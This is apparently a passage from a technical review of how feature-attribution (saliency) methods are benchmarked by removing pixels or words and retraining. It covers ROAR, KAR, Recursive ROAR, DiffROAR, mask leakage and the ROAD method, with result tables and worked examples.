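The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower accuracy is better. The SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rows show the versions built on the plain gradient.

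| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random control | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
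| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random control on all three datasets, and also worse than the Sobel filter. The gaps were modest on ImageNet and large on Birdsnap, where removing pixels at random lowered accuracy by 28.5 points and removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 6.4 points.

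SmoothGrad looks even worse. On Food 101, a classifier trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks as most important loses only 1.4 points of accuracy. Accuracy is 8.34% when the top 90% according to SmoothGrad-Squared is removed instead, although the two methods differ only in the squaring. Squaring without the noisy copies made the three basic methods only slightly better than random removal, so squaring alone cannot explain all of this difference. The shape of the regions that these methods remove may explain some of the rest.

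VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared get nearly the same scores in almost every case, which is expected if the noisy gradients average to about zero. Their results depend on the base method. On ImageNet, accuracy falls to 10.41% when VarGrad uses the gradient and to 25.25% when it uses integrated gradients. On Birdsnap, the best version uses guided backpropagation and lowers accuracy to 5.20%.

The first row of the table is a less useful reference point than it looks, at least for ImageNet. Removing the 10% of pixels that a method ranks lowest should barely reduce accuracy, and on Food 101 and Birdsnap it falls by less than half a point with the best methods. On ImageNet, no method got above 73.96%, 2.7 points below the original. This may be because Hooker and colleagues prepared the training images in the way normally used for test images, probably without the random cropping that helps a classifier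 generalise. Whatever the cause, the random control is a fairer comparison because its images were prepared the same way.

### Where the summary goes further than the numbers

The workshop paper states that the three basic methods did worse than random at every fraction of removal and on every dataset. The paper's own results contain an exception. At 10% removal, lower accuracy being better, guided backpropagation beat the random control on all three collections:

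| Accuracy with 10% removed | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 72.65 | 80.66 | 60.11 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 80.06 | 58.47 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 71.28 | 78.35 | 54.67 |

The margin on ImageNet is only 0.36 points, compared with the uncertainty of 0.13 points that Hooker and colleagues report for the random control at 90% removal. Adding SmoothGrad to guided backpropagation widens the margin to between 1.4 and 5.4 points. This combination also beat random removal at 30% on all three datasets, but by 70% it had fallen behind random removal on all of them.

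Guided backpropagation was also ahead of the Sobel edge filter on Food 101 at 10%, 30% and 50%, by 1.66 points at 50%, although Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods were no better than the filter at any fraction.

These exceptions are small compared with the results at 90% removal, and they don't include the gradient or integrated gradients, which did worse than random removal at 10% too. But they matter for how people use saliency maps. Someone reading a heatmap looks at the brightest patches, perhaps the top tenth of the picture, while accuracy at 90% removal depends on which pixels a method ranks in the bottom tenth, where hardly anyone looks.

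The abstract of the NeurIPS version has more careful wording: many popular methods are not better than random.

### Later runs on smaller data

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the central result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They removed 90% of the pixels on three smaller datasets with three different networks, and retrained five times for each result. All three methods they tested did worse than random removal on all three datasets, but the order among the methods changed from one dataset to the next. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 78.62% after random removal, 88.93% after removal by gradient and 97.02% after removal by integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.34% after random removal and 74.05% after removal by gradient, and SmoothGrad did worst, at 84.16%. On STL10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, integrated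 gradients was within half a point of random removal.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) reported a milder result on CIFAR-10. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.5562 for random removal, 0.5568 for the gradient and 0.5536 for SmoothGrad, so both methods performed about as well as random removal, not clearly worse. The area averages over all the fractions removed, so it can hide a gap at the smallest or largest fractions. Implementation choices could also matter, since ranking pixels by signed score or by absolute value makes a large difference.

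Attribution methods can also do well in such runs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell to about 30% after retraining with half the pixels removed by its method, the lowest of the methods it compared. Cai and colleagues' classifiers kept 63.34% accuracy on the same dataset after losing 90% of their pixels at random, though they used their own network. As the three-feature example shows, the Spectral Integrated Gradients result supports only the conclusion that the removed pixels held class information that a new classifier could not get from the rest. This is narrower than the paper's claim that its method finds the features essential to the model's decisions.

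### KAR: keeping the top features instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the experiment the other way round. KAR, or Keep And Retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces all the others, so a good ranking should leave accuracy high. Keeping the top 10% and removing the top 90% both leave a tenth of the picture, from opposite ends of the ranking. With only the top 10% left, the accuracies in per cent were as follows, and here higher is better:

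| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 63.60 | 68.13 | 37.24 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 69.08 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 78.82 | 57.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 82.35 | 62.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 77.31 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.47 | 83.30 | 64.64 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 73.05 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 74.24 | 55.03 |

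The three basic methods now beat the random control on every collection, by 4 to 7 points on ImageNet and by 20 to 25 on Birdsnap. SmoothGrad, which did badly under ROAR, is the best method in the table on Food 101 and Birdsnap. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do worse than the basic methods on all three collections, and on ImageNet they do not beat the random control.

On Food 101, a model retrained on only the 10% of pixels that the gradient ranks highest reaches 78.82% accuracy, and one retrained on only the lowest-ranked 10% reaches 78.36%, compared with about 68% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking are therefore more informative than a random selection, which is evidence against the idea that the gradient's scores are no better than chance. The lowest-ranked pixels are probably informative because they include those with large negative scores, which ROAR leaves in place.

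VarGrad's 53.38% on ImageNet may be partly an accident. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 63.25% with the same fraction of pixels kept, and the two methods are within a tenth of a point of each other at every larger fraction. A failed training run among the five could produce such a gap. Even 63.25% is a poor result for the pixels a method ranks as most important, though neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information and may be less useful to a classifier than the same number scattered across the image.

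Hooker and colleagues set KAR aside because it separated the methods poorly. They suggest this is because keeping accuracy high is the easier task. With half of each ImageNet picture left, accuracy across the twelve attribution methods ranged from 71.09% to 72.66% under KAR, and from 39.23% to 72.26% under ROAR. The redundancy of photographs explains much of the narrow range under KAR. On ImageNet, keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.60% accuracy, and no altered dataset gave more than 73.96%, so a method can beat random selection by only about ten points. Under ROAR the possible margin is more than sixty points, since accuracy can fall to the 0.1% expected from pure guessing. Birdsnap leaves more room above the random control, and KAR separates the methods there.

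Cai and colleagues think rejecting KAR was a mistake. They argue that Hooker and colleagues mixed methods whose scores have a sign with methods such as VarGrad that yield only magnitudes, and that ROAR's wide range comes mainly from the gap between these two groups. The ImageNet results support this. Among the six methods that keep the sign (the three basic ones, with and without SmoothGrad), accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left span 5.5 points under ROAR and 4.1 under KAR, so the two procedures separate these methods about equally well.

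In Cai and colleagues' experiments, KAR ranked integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third on all three datasets, all above the random control. They count this in KAR's favour because they expected that order from theory. This is weaker support than it may seem, because if researchers trust a test for confirming their expectations, they can't also use it to check them. The top two methods are also practically tied on CIFAR-10, at 83.86% and 83.45%. A better argument for KAR is that its ranking stayed the same across datasets, while ROAR's changed.

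Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, also give a reason to test both removing the top-ranked pixels and keeping only those pixels. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels as one large block. If a method finds the right half of the picture but orders the pixels within it badly, removing that half gives the same score as a perfect order would. Keeping only the top 10% exposes the error, because the wrong pixels are the only ones left. The score after removing the top 90% depends on whether the method has correctly identified the least useful 10%. The researchers therefore ran both procedures on ImageNet, a collection of scenes and overhead photographs of cars, and combined the results into one score.

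### What Hooker and colleagues concluded

Hooker and colleagues based their conclusions on ROAR and put KAR in an appendix. They concluded that the common basic methods identify important features no more accurately than a random guess, and that people should not assume averaging many maps makes a method more accurate. SmoothGrad needs 15 times as many gradient computations as a single map, but in most comparisons it was no more accurate. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared need the same number of computations as SmoothGrad and far outperformed random removal on every collection and with every underlying method.

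"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" describes its findings as most pressing for fields such as healthcare and credit scoring, where a wrong explanation can hurt someone. The paper does not recommend one method for every task, since the best underlying method differed between Birdsnap and the other two datasets. It leaves open why squaring the noisy maps before averaging makes so much difference, and calls for more research on it.

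## Redundant features, negative scores and the change of model

One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Hooker and colleagues' paper called the idea behind ROAR simple, original and clever, and then asked what the procedure measures. In the reviewer's view, ROAR does not test whether a saliency map is faithful to the original model. The argument has three premises:

1. A feature attribution makes a claim about one trained model, with its own particular weights.
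2. ROAR measures the accuracy of other models, which start from new random weights and learn from altered inputs.
3. A new model can learn from any feature left in the altered inputs, including features that the explained model ignored.

If these hold, accuracy after retraining depends on how much information about the label is left in the data, which may differ from what the explained model relied on. The disagreement is over how often a new model of the same design relies on different features, not over what an attribution means or which models ROAR trains.

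The reviewer's example was Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which a patch in the corner reveals the label. If a model uses only the patch, a faithful map marks only the patch. When the tester erases the patch from every image, the new model learns to use the digits instead and accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score. A map that marks both the patch and the digit gets a much better score, because erasing both leaves nothing to learn from, even though the explained model never used the digit. The hospital tag on the chest radiographs could cause the same problem. If the lungs also show the disease, ROAR would give a poor score to the map that exposed the model's reliance on the tag.

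Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they explain, and they respond by considering the possible results. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, the inputs may have been of no use to the model, in which case the attribution's poor score is justified. This includes inputs whose information the model can't exploit, such as a curved relationship when the model is linear. The inputs may instead have been redundant, which they say ROAR can detect, as in their 16-feature experiment.

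This reply is convincing when accuracy falls well below the random control. A network with the same architecture, data and training routine will probably use much the same evidence, so if the new network is much less accurate without a feature, the original probably used it. To help check this, another reviewer suggested training two identical networks from different random seeds and comparing their attributions.

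The reply is weaker when accuracy stays high after removal and retraining. In the three-feature example, the model used a feature with no information about the label to cancel a nuisance, and ROAR gives no credit to an attribution that finds this feature. In the decoy example, the information is redundant. The 16-feature experiment doesn't support the reply in that case, because its correct ranking put every informative feature first, including those that duplicated one another. A good ROAR score is therefore fair evidence that a method found features the model used, while a poor score is much weaker evidence that it did not. Hooker and colleagues' best-known result, that the basic methods do no better than random removal, is based on poor scores.

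After discussing the paper, the reviewers asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR measures. They also asked for a test of a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, because the procedure might favour coarse maps over speckled ones. The published results include no coarse method.

### Two copies of one feature

Redundant features can keep a test from detecting even a perfect attribution. Let $z$ be a random number with mean zero that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and let the label be 1 when $z$ is positive. The inputs are $x_1 = z$, $x_2 = z$ and $x_3$, which is unrelated to the label. The model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and predicts 1 when $f(x)$ is positive. It is always right, and it ignores $x_2$ and $x_3$.

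A faithful attribution gives $x_1$ all the credit. The other two features both get zero, so either can come second in the ranking. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a new linear model trained after the tester replaces the top-ranked features with their mean, which is zero. Lower accuracy is a better score for the attribution.

| Ranking | None removed | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
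| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ (faithful) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (faithful) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ (unfaithful) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Random order for each example | 100 | 100 | 83 |

Removing the only feature the model uses does not lower accuracy, because the new model uses the copy instead. With two features removed, the faithful ranking in the first row does worse than random removal, and the unfaithful ranking gets the best possible score. A deletion test on the original model would distinguish the two rankings at the first step, because accuracy drops to 50% without $x_1$ and stays at 100% without $x_2$.

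In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues describe an exception of this kind for decision stumps, very simple rules that look at only a few of their inputs. Their example is $Y = (A \text{ or } D)$. They write that when features are redundant, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one, so the tester must recompute the attributions after each retraining. They consider ROAR valid for linear models and neural networks, where every feature can contribute to a prediction. Recomputing the attributions was impractical in their own experiments, and they say the results show that deep networks don't need it.

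But a feature that can contribute may still have a weight of zero. The model in the table is linear, and it fails in the same way as the stump. Whether such models occur in practice depends on how they are trained. A least-squares fit that keeps its weights as small as possible would split the weight equally between the two copies, and both would rank above $x_3$. L1 regularization, a training penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of several near-copies and drop the others. This is probably why the manuscript sent to reviewers contained a warning about L1 regularization, which puzzled two of them.

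### Recomputing the ranking after each retraining

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) applies Hooker and colleagues' remedy to text. Its procedure, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% of words that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new model, computes fresh attributions with that model, masks another 10%, and continues until every word is masked. Masked words keep their place, so the text's length does not change.

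Suppose a film review says the film was great and the writer liked it. A model may rely on "great" alone. After ordinary ROAR masks that word, "liked" still reveals the sentiment, so accuracy stays high. Under Recursive ROAR, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" high in the next round and the tester masks it. In the three-input example, Recursive ROAR removes $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and accuracy falls to 50%. A method that always pointed to an unused feature would leave accuracy at 100%.

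Madsen and colleagues also repeated the 16-feature experiment, using a linear model's weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, and ordinary ROAR did worse. So a ranking computed only once can fail for a linear model, where Hooker and colleagues considered ROAR valid. Their version of the experiment could not show this because its rankings were fixed in advance rather than computed by an attribution method.

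To summarise a whole curve in one number, Madsen and colleagues compare it with the curve for masking random words. Let $x_i$ be the fraction masked at step $i$ of $I$, $p_i$ the model's performance with the attribution's ranking, and $b_i$ its performance with random masking. Their measure, the relative area between curves, is

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac12 (x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac12 (x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

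The denominator is the area for an ideal method, which would immediately cut performance to the level of a fully masked text. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

They tested two kinds of model on eight datasets. One was an LSTM, which reads text word by word and uses attention weights to determine how much each word counts towards the answer. They treated these weights as one more attribution method. The other was RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model. The table gives RACU in per cent for four of the datasets: hospital records that show whether a patient has diabetes, film reviews, pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model must name, and artificial questions that need facts from three sentences.

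| Model and method | Diabetes | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Three-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 66.5 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 77.7 |
| LSTM, gradient | 57.4 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 73.0 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.4 | −10.7 | 53.9 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 11.4 | 32.5 | −13.9 | 25.9 |
| RoBERTa, gradient | 57.9 | 25.4 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa, gradient times input | 53.4 | 16.9 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
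| RoBERTa, integrated gradients | 26.1 | 35.1 | 56.7 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every dataset and model. Integrated gradients has the highest score on film reviews with both models and the lowest on diabetes with both. On sentence pairs it is the worst method for the LSTM and the best for RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and that practitioners have to measure it for their own model and task. Hooker and colleagues, by contrast, described their results for the basic methods as remarkably consistent across datasets.

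Redundancy affected the results most on the diabetes records, which average more than 2,000 words. With both models, the gradient beat random masking on these records only under Recursive ROAR, so ordinary ROAR gave no evidence that the gradient worked.

Madsen and colleagues treat a result no better than random as evidence that a method is unfaithful, whereas under ordinary ROAR they would call it inconclusive. This is a little too strong, because masking 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words) at a time can leave copies behind within a step. When they used the gradient to choose tokens and masked them one at a time, RoBERTa's accuracy on the three-fact questions was 30% after ten tokens. With 10% steps, it was still 65% after about 30 tokens. The pattern of masks can also reveal the label and raise accuracy, which makes a method look less faithful than it is.

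Recursion also makes the change of model more extreme. Only the first ranking explains the original model, and each later one explains a model retrained during the test. Madsen and colleagues accept that the procedure can evaluate attributions for an architecture but not for one particular trained model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursion but drops the retraining. It fine-tunes the model on masked text beforehand, so that it can handle masks, and checks at each step that the masked input still resembles the training data. The test then applies to the model in use, and even to a single text, but only if the model's developers have trained it this way.

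### What a minus sign does to the ranking

ROAR removes features from the highest score to the lowest, so a feature with a large negative score is still in the image after 90% of the pixels have been removed, even if the model is very sensitive to it.

The meaning of a negative score depends on the method. With integrated gradients, it means the feature lowered the class score relative to the baseline. With the plain gradient, it means brightening the pixel would lower the class score, which doesn't show whether the pixel's current value supports the class. For example, a dark pupil can be good evidence for a bird and have a negative gradient. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, while Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values.

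Squaring the scores changes the ranking in the same way as deleting the minus signs, which is why it lifted the three basic methods slightly above random removal. Guided backpropagation benefited especially, by 8.43 points with 90% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues inferred that the size of a score may be a far better indicator of importance than its sign. The signs therefore explain why the basic methods did worse than random removal, but not why they beat it by so little after squaring.

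Cai and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, trace ROAR's bleak results to an assumption about what should be left after removal. Write $N$ for all the features, $S$ for those most important to the model, $y$ for the label and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A tilde marks the altered data. ROAR's expectation is then

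$$I(N; y) \gg 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde{I}(N \setminus S;\, y) \approx 0$$

Cai and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect that removing the features that matter most to the model will leave almost nothing to learn from, because ordinary training does not guarantee that a model uses every informative feature or weights each one by its true value. A model that has learned too little will overlook some features, and redundancy makes others unnecessary. Negative scores also leave information behind, and Cai and colleagues prove that the amount can grow during the test.

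Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of each of the ten digits, and a vertical stroke appears in 90 of the 1s, 60 of the 7s and nowhere else. In the 1s the stroke supports the label, so it gets a positive score and is removed. In the 7s it counts as evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and stays. Removal raises the share of 7s among the pictures with the stroke from 40% to 100%, and the mutual information between the stroke and the label 7 from 0.09 to 0.23 bits. The stroke is therefore more useful to the new model for identifying 7s than it was to the old one. Cai and colleagues' proof likewise assumes that removal deletes the shared feature from every picture of one class and leaves it intact in the other. Real attributions only approximate this, but Cai and colleagues show pictures in which removal by integrated gradients leaves the shape of a 1 inside a 7 and of a 4 inside a 9.

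They also prove that a feature can support a class and still get a negative attribution score. A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that raises one class's score can still lower that class's probability by raising another class's score more. For example, if a classifier has only two classes, the digits 7 and 1, and a pixel raises the score for 7 from 5 to 6 and the score for 1 from 2 to 4, the probability of a 7 falls from 95% to 88%. This cannot explain the original ROAR results, because Hooker and colleagues computed their attributions from the scores before this conversion, where the pixel would get positive credit.

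### Cai and colleagues' correction and the new ranking

The simplest repair is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|. In their example, accuracy then falls 6% below the level for random removal. But a new model can still recover redundant information that the explained model ignored. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer KAR, which keeps the top features and tests whether a method finds features that influence the model, without requiring it to find every feature relevant to the task.

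They also reduce the change of model with KAFT (keep and fine-tune), which starts from the explained model and trains it further on altered pictures. KAFT-C trains only the last layer, the classification head, so the features that the network extracts stay the same. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes features by the absolute size of their scores and trains the head in the same way. For a good method, accuracy should stay high in KAFT-C and fall fast in |RAFT-C|, and the area between the two curves gives one score.

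They ran both tests on the three small datasets from their earlier comparison and on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and with SwinT, a transformer. Three methods joined the ImageNet tests: gradient times input, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many baselines) and smoothed integrated gradients (which adds noise along the path). Higher scores are better:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
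|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.01 | −1.44 | −0.41 | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.48 | 5.24 | 0.92 | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | – | – | – | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.48 | 20.03 | 21.67 | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | – | – | – | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | – | – | – | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients, which ranked below random removal under ROAR, ranks first on all three small datasets. On ImageNet, smoothed integrated gradients ranks first with both networks. The plain gradient ranks last in every column.

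Integrated gradients nearly fails on SwinT, where its curves stay close to those for random removal. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the straight path from the baseline may run through a region where the gradient is uninformative, or that features may cancel each other along the path. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both partial derivatives are zero along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero. Adding noise moves the path off the line $x_1 = x_2$, which may be why the smoothed version does so well.

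Integrated gradients' lead on the other networks may be overstated, because Cai and colleagues replace removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses. The test and the method therefore treat the same pixel values as missing. They defend this choice by arguing that an attribution only makes sense relative to its baseline. A critic could argue in response that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have no baseline, so they are being tested with integrated gradients' baseline.

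Signs also still matter, because KAFT-C ranks features by signed score. With half the pixels gone on the ResNet-50, accuracy was as follows:

| Ranking | Top half kept, signed scores (higher is better) | Top half removed, by size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 38.11 | 38.11 |
| Gradient | 32.43 | 27.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.85 | 18.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 50.13 | 20.94 |

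SmoothGrad does worse than random when pixels are ranked by signed score, but better than integrated gradients when the sign is ignored. The sizes of its scores are clearly informative, and much of integrated gradients' advantage comes from its meaningful signs. Part of ROAR's finding still holds after the correction for a user who ranks pixels by signed score, since the plain gradient and SmoothGrad still do worse than random at this level. Cai and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, the two best methods under ROAR, so it is unclear where these would stand in the new ranking.

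### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Cai and colleagues suggest that ROAR is more useful when read together with KAR. If a method works, a model trained on the tenth of the pixels that the method ranks highest should be more accurate than one trained on the tenth it ranks lowest. In their small experiments, only integrated gradients meets this condition on all three datasets. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail on CIFAR-10 and STL10.

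*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) had already made this comparison into a measure called DiffROAR. It ranks features by the size of the gradient, which avoids the sign problem, and for each percentage $k$ takes the difference between the accuracies of two retrained models:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept})$$

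A positive value means that features with large gradients carry more information about the label than features with small ones. Both models train on equally sparse pictures, so the damage from removal partly cancels, but the effect of redundancy remains. In the three-input example, a faithful ranking of $x_1, x_3, x_2$ scores zero because it has a copy of $z$ at each end.

The paper found that in models with ordinary training, gradients can badly violate the assumption that large values mark the informative features. The gradients of adversarially trained models, which learn from inputs altered slightly to increase their errors as much as possible, satisfied it much better. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, simple adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard ones at $k = 10$, and their scores were positive at every level below 100%. ResNet-50s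 showed the same contrast on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the scores on all four datasets. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the gradient's poor results under ROAR may be due as much to the usual way of training image classifiers as to the gradient itself.

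## What the shape of the removed region gives away

ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour and relies on the new classifier to ignore the flat patches. The colour is the same in every picture, but the patches vary in position and shape because the attribution method selects different pixels in each one. If the position or shape of the removed region carries information about the label, which is called mask leakage, the new classifier can learn to predict the label from it.

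### A four-pixel example

Suppose a dataset contains four-pixel pictures from two equally common classes. In class A pixel 1 is white, and in class B pixel 3 is white. Every other pixel is dark grey or light grey at random. The model's score for A is 1 if pixel 1 is white and 0 otherwise, and its score for B depends on pixel 3 in the same way. A perfect attribution for the predicted class therefore assigns all the credit to pixel 1 in pictures of A and to pixel 3 in pictures of B.

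The tester replaces the top-ranked pixel in every picture with the mean colour, which appears nowhere in the original pictures. The three remaining pixels hold no information about the class, but the replaced pixel is always first in pictures of A and third in pictures of B. A new classifier can use that position to label every picture correctly, so accuracy does not drop and the perfect attribution looks worthless.

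The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that a retrained classifier can reach. Lower is better for the attribution.

| Pixels removed | Filled with the mean colour | Filled with dark or light grey at random |
|---|---|---|
| The white pixel (perfect attribution) | 100 | 50 |
| One pixel at random | 100 | 87.5 |
| The white pixel and one other at random | 83 | 50 |
| Pixels 1 and 3 in every picture | 50 | 50 |

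Filling the removed pixels with random greys hides the shape of the removed region, and the perfect attribution then clearly beats random removal. The two are tied when the fill is the mean colour. The map with the best score in the mean-colour column marks pixels 1 and 3 in every picture, although one of them never affects the model's score, which the map is supposed to explain.

Hooker and colleagues wanted a replacement value that occurs in the training data and is independent of the label. The mean colour meets both conditions here, since it is equally common in A and B, but its position depends on the label.

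### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, work out how much a mask can distort the result. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask, $x'$ for the altered picture and $I$ for mutual information, as before. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left-hand side is the information about the class in the altered picture, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the information about the class that the picture adds once the mask is known, and this is the quantity a tester wants. $I(C;M)$ is the information about the class in the mask alone, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is the information the mask adds once the altered picture is known.

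In the four-pixel example, the perfect attribution's mask always reveals the class, so $I(C;M)$ is 1 bit and the picture adds no further information about the class. If the removed pixels are filled with the mean colour, the mask is visible in the picture, so the last term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to tell two classes apart. If they are filled with random greys, the picture hides the mask, so the last term rises to 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A tester can't prevent a good attribution's mask from depending on the class, but can choose a fill that hides the mask.

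Mutual information is hard to compute for photographs, so Rong and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy lies between these limits:

$$\frac{1+I(x';C)}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1-I(x';C)\big)$$

$H_2^{-1}$ is the inverse of the entropy of a two-way choice, taken between 0.5 and 1. For example, half a bit of information means an accuracy between 75% and 89%.

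They then measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training classifiers on the masks alone. The masks came from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each used on its own and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the intact photographs. A separate small network learned to identify the pixels replaced by the mean colour with almost no mistakes, so the mean colour does not hide the masks.

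With ordinary retraining and the same attribution method, accuracy stayed between 73.7% and 75.6% as the share of removed pixels rose from 10% to 70%. A classifier that relies mostly on the mask would produce such a flat curve, although redundant pixels could produce one too.

Mask leakage raises accuracy whichever end of the ranking the tester removes. It therefore hurts a method's score under ROAR, where accuracy should fall, and helps it under KAR, where accuracy should stay high. Rong and colleagues give the extreme example of a map that causes pixels to be removed from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other, which gets the best possible KAR score without explaining anything. Leakage may partly explain why SmoothGrad did so badly under ROAR in Hooker and colleagues' experiments and so well under KAR. Cai and colleagues' explanation, that pixels with negative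 scores stay in the picture, would also account for this reversal, and both effects could contribute.

### ROAD: filling the hole from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues call their repair ROAD, for Remove and Debias. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels in each test picture and remove the top fraction, as in ROAR.
2. Set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours.
3. Where some of those neighbours are missing too, treat every missing pixel as an unknown and solve all the equations together.
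4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
5. Run the original model on the altered pictures and record its accuracy.

Write $e_1,\dots,e_4$ for the values of the four neighbours that share an edge with the removed pixel, and $d_1,\dots,d_4$ for the four diagonal ones. Before the noise, the pixel's new value is

$$x = \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{4} e_k + \frac1{12}\sum_{k=1}^{4} d_k$$

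Diagonal neighbours get half the weight because they are two steps away along the grid, and the eight weights add up to 1. The weighted average is a good guess because adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89. Without the noise, a network could learn to spot the pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

The filled pixels are much harder to detect than patches of mean colour, though a trained network still finds some of them. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network that fills the holes with plausible content. It hid the mask best, but it needed its own training, sometimes added features such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and left artefacts when most of the picture had been removed.

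They ranked their eight attribution methods under different versions of the test to see whether interpolation made it more consistent. The table gives the rank correlations between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food 101, mean colour | Food 101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top pixels removed first and bottom pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
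| Top first and bottom first, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With retraining and original model, top first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With retraining and original model, bottom first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support dropping retraining. With interpolation, the original model gives nearly the same ranking of methods as a retrained one on both collections. Scoring integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR.

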